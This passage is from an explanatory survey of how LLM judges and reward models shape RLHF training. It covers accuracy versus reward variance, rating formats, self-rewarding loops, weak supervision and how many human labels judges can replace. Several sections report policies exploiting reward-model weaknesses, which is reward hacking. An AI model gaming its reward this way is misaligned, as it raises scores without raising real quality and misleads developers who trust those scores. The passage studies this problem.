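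|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Lai and colleagues report that verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at only 0.37 with the policies' results, compared with 0.95 for the share of verdicts that were correct for a sound reason. Without RRM-32B, whose run collapsed, the correlations among the six judges in the table are 0.81 and 0.90, so accuracy's low correlation is mostly due to that one run. Accuracy predicted the results fairly well except when the policy could exploit a weakness in the judge. The judges rewarded for sound reasons also had help from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro,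 which wrote the reference explanations.

Other comparisons also find that accuracy only partly predicts how well the trained model performs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive relationship between the two, and suggests that it weakens further when the benchmark's prompts differ from those used to test the trained model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), accuracy was the best of several measures for predicting how much people liked the trained model. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories may have predicted this better than its average accuracy, probably because the model being trained can exploit a weakness in any one category.

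### Why an accurate judge can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, which applies even when the reward model makes no mistakes. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, learn slowly if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

Suppose a policy writes answer 1 with probability $p$ and answer 2 otherwise, and training adjusts a single number θ, with $p = \sigma(\theta)$. The average reward is $p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2$, and its slope is

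$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

If $p$ is 0.5, rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 give a slope of 0.15, while rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 give a slope of 0.005. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but the second gives a training signal only one-thirtieth as strong, because changing the policy hardly changes the average reward under it.

With many possible answers, the corresponding measure is the reward variance:

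$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers from the current policy. Razin and colleagues proved that raising the average reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, with the variance averaged over prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The same lower bound applies to gains in true quality.

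The variance of a judge's scores depends on what the policy writes, so a judge with a wide range of scores can still produce low variance. Suppose a judge gives fluent essays about 0.9 and gibberish about 0.1, and ranks the fluent essays correctly by tiny differences in score. It can quickly train a weak model to stop writing gibberish, but a model that already writes fluently would learn very slowly from it. The best judge to train with therefore depends on the model being trained.

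To test the theory, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, and treated an existing reward model as the true measure of quality. They trained new reward models on different mixtures of pairs written by the policy and pairs written by other models. They also made a version of the true reward with the scores closer together but every ranking unchanged. The table shows the properties of five of the seven rewards, all normalised to the same overall scale.

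| Reward | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

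The compressed reward improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. But with longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and quality could fall as the policy exploited their errors. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated with variance at 0.83 and with a combination of variance and accuracy at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, two of which were designed to be perfectly accurate.

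In a second experiment with four public reward models, which one worked best depended on the policy being trained. Training on the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in that model's own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policy. Low accuracy and low variance can therefore each make training less effective.

This problem takes a different form with pairwise judges. If a judge is consistent, its win rates are spread just as widely no matter how close the answers are in quality. But if its verdicts on close answers are almost random, each answer's expected win rate is near one half and the objective is flat again. Training then depends on how accurately the judge compares the policy's own answers.

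### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

Suppose a benchmark contains 80% easy pairs and 20% pairs of answers from the policy, which are harder to tell apart.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy pairs | 98% | 85% |
| Accuracy on the policy's pairs | 55% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.4% | 82.0% |
| Signal on the policy's pairs | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Data needed on those pairs, relative to perfect labels | 100 | 6.25 |

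A judge's signal is twice its accuracy minus one, and the data needed scales with one over the signal squared, as with randomly flipped labels. On the pairs that reinforcement learning uses, judge B's signal is four times as strong as judge A's, so training on its verdicts needs one-sixteenth of the data, even though judge A scores more than 7 points higher on the benchmark.

For a dataset made only of easy pairs, the developer should choose judge A, because training on its verdicts would require about half as much data as training on judge B's. The calculation also assumes that the judges' errors are random rather than consistently biased.

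This reversal occurred in an experiment by Razin and colleagues. A reward model trained on other models' answers was more accurate on those answers than one trained on the policy's answers (76.2% to 63.0%), but less accurate on the policy's answers (58.7% to 66.0%). By the same formula, it would need about 3.4 times as much data as the other reward model on the policy's answers. Reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Their lower variance may have contributed to the slow learning.

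### Finer scores without higher accuracy

The way a judge reports its assessments can also affect how well a model learns from them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the judge checked each answer against a list of criteria written for the question. It either marked each criterion true or false, or rated from 0 to 10 how well the answer met it.

Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence by itself, because ratings would win at least 10 about 23% of the time if the two methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent. The result depended heavily on the judge. Ratings won seven of eight comparisons when gpt-oss-20b was the judge and only three of eight when it was Qwen2.5-3B.

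The judges' accuracy doesn't explain this difference. The researchers checked the verdicts against a majority vote of three stronger models. Ratings made gpt-oss-20b less accurate in all four settings, yet the policies trained on its verdicts usually improved. Ratings made Qwen2.5-3B more accurate in three of four settings, but the policies trained on its verdicts did worse more often than not.

A likely reason for the gains with gpt-oss-20b is that ratings produced fewer ties. If one answer explains a drug's side effects thoroughly and another barely mentions them, a judge may mark both "true" but might rate them 9 and 6. GRPO can't favour the better answer when the two are tied. Ratings reduced the share of tied answers in all eight settings, but breaking ties won't help if a weak judge's extra distinctions are mostly noise.

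In the study's other experiments, the judge's accuracy and the training results were more closely linked. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight. Checking all the criteria in one call made verdicts less accurate in seven of eight settings and gave a better policy in only six of 16 comparisons.

These results may not carry over to pairwise judging. The judge scored single answers against criteria, and a pairwise judge that has to pick a winner can't create ties in the same way. The main policies also had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and another model graded the results.

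### Can a model surpass its judge?

A judge only has to recognise the better of two answers, not write good ones. DPO can also train a model to write better answers than either one in a pair, and a judge's random mistakes can average out in training.

In Mukherjee and Sitaram's results on RewardBench 2, some trained models were probably more accurate than the judges that labeled their training data. The 50 judges averaged 68% on these pairs after judging both orders, while models trained on the verdicts of a 7B or 9B judge ranked 91% to 94% of held-out pairs correctly. But length predicts nearly all of these labels, so the trained models may simply have learned to go by length more consistently than their judges did.

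Averaging can't remove a consistent error, as the results on adversarial LLMBar pairs showed. If the judge can't detect a certain kind of mistake, training on its verdicts won't teach the policy to avoid it.

Recognising a good answer can also be hard. In *Libra*'s mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly rejected 9% of correct solutions but accepted 33% of incorrect ones. *Libra*'s own best judge still accepted 25% of incorrect solutions. Training on ordinary problems, with no judging involved, raised accuracy on the test from 76.2% to 77.1%. Judging and answering evidently share some skills, which limits how much better a model can be at one than the other.

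Experiments with weak supervisors give mixed evidence on whether a more accurate judge trains a better model. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong models on a weaker model's labels. The strong models consistently outperformed their supervisor but did much worse than they would have with correct labels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites this work as evidence that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that a weak model's preference labels can train a stronger model better than human labels do. Human labels also contain mistakes, so this result doesn't show that the weak model's labels were nearly perfect.

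A self-rewarding model judges its own answers. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta introduced the term in 2024. Their version of Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from about 10% to 20%. They didn't run a third round, so the experiment doesn't show when the gains would have stopped.

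In a newer test by Lai and colleagues, one of the judges was Qwen3-8B, the same model the policy started from. That judge stayed fixed while the policy changed.

| Test | Before training | Qwen3-8B as judge | Best 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2 | 26.5 | 46.6 | 60.2 |
| WildBench | 72.8 | 79.4 | 92.6 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 42.9 | 52.8 | 55.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 32.0 | 35.0 | 31.6 |
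| Mathematics, science and coding (average of four) | 64.2 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| Average of all eight | 53.9 | 58.1 | 61.7 |

Qwen3-8B gained 4.2 points when trained on its own verdicts and 7.8 with the best judge, so a model can improve considerably without a judge better than itself. But the large gains were in open-ended conversation, where other models score the benchmarks (Arena-Hard and WildBench). The average on mathematics, science and coding fell slightly with both judges, so the model became better at conversation but not at solving problems. The training prompts came from general chat, though, and the *Libra* experiment shows that judges can help with mathematics.

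A self-rewarding loop should slow down when the model can no longer distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. If its accuracy in judging its own pairs falls from 70% to 55% as the answers become more alike, it needs 16 times as much data to learn the same preference. Improving the judge along with the policy could postpone the slowdown. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, training the 8B judge to give sound reasons raised the policy's average score from 58.1 to 59.7, but that training relied on labels and explanations from outside the model.

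### How far verdicts can replace human labels

A developer needs some human labels to find a judge's consistent errors, and the judge can replace only a limited number of human labels.

Suppose a developer wants to measure how often people prefer a new model's answers to an old one's. The developer collects human labels for some pairs and the judge's verdicts for those pairs and unlimited others. The human labels correct the judge's average error, while the verdicts reduce random variation. If each model wins about half the time, and the judge disagrees with people on a share $e$ of pairs, equally often in each direction, the best correction of this kind reduces the human labels needed to a fraction

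$$1-(1-2e)^2 = 4e(1-e)$$

of the original number. With a judge that disagrees on 20% of pairs, 640 human labels can do the work of 1,000. At 10% disagreement the number falls to 360, and at 5% to 190. No number of extra verdicts can reduce it further.

Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in 2024 that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's errors can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. Their theorem is about measuring models rather than training them, but a developer needs such measurements to tell whether a model has surpassed its judge.

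Human labels can be more useful in training if the developer uses them to correct the judge. With 256 human labels per test, Mukherjee and Sitaram's classifier raised average accuracy from 56.8% to 68.2% across 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. Nearly all of the classifier's advantage over cheaper fixes, such as judging each pair in both orders, came from the two benchmarks where length strongly predicts the right answer. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena pairs, where length predicts little, the classifier did no better than those fixes. A classifier trained on one benchmark generally failed on others, so a developer would need new human labels for each new kind of pair.
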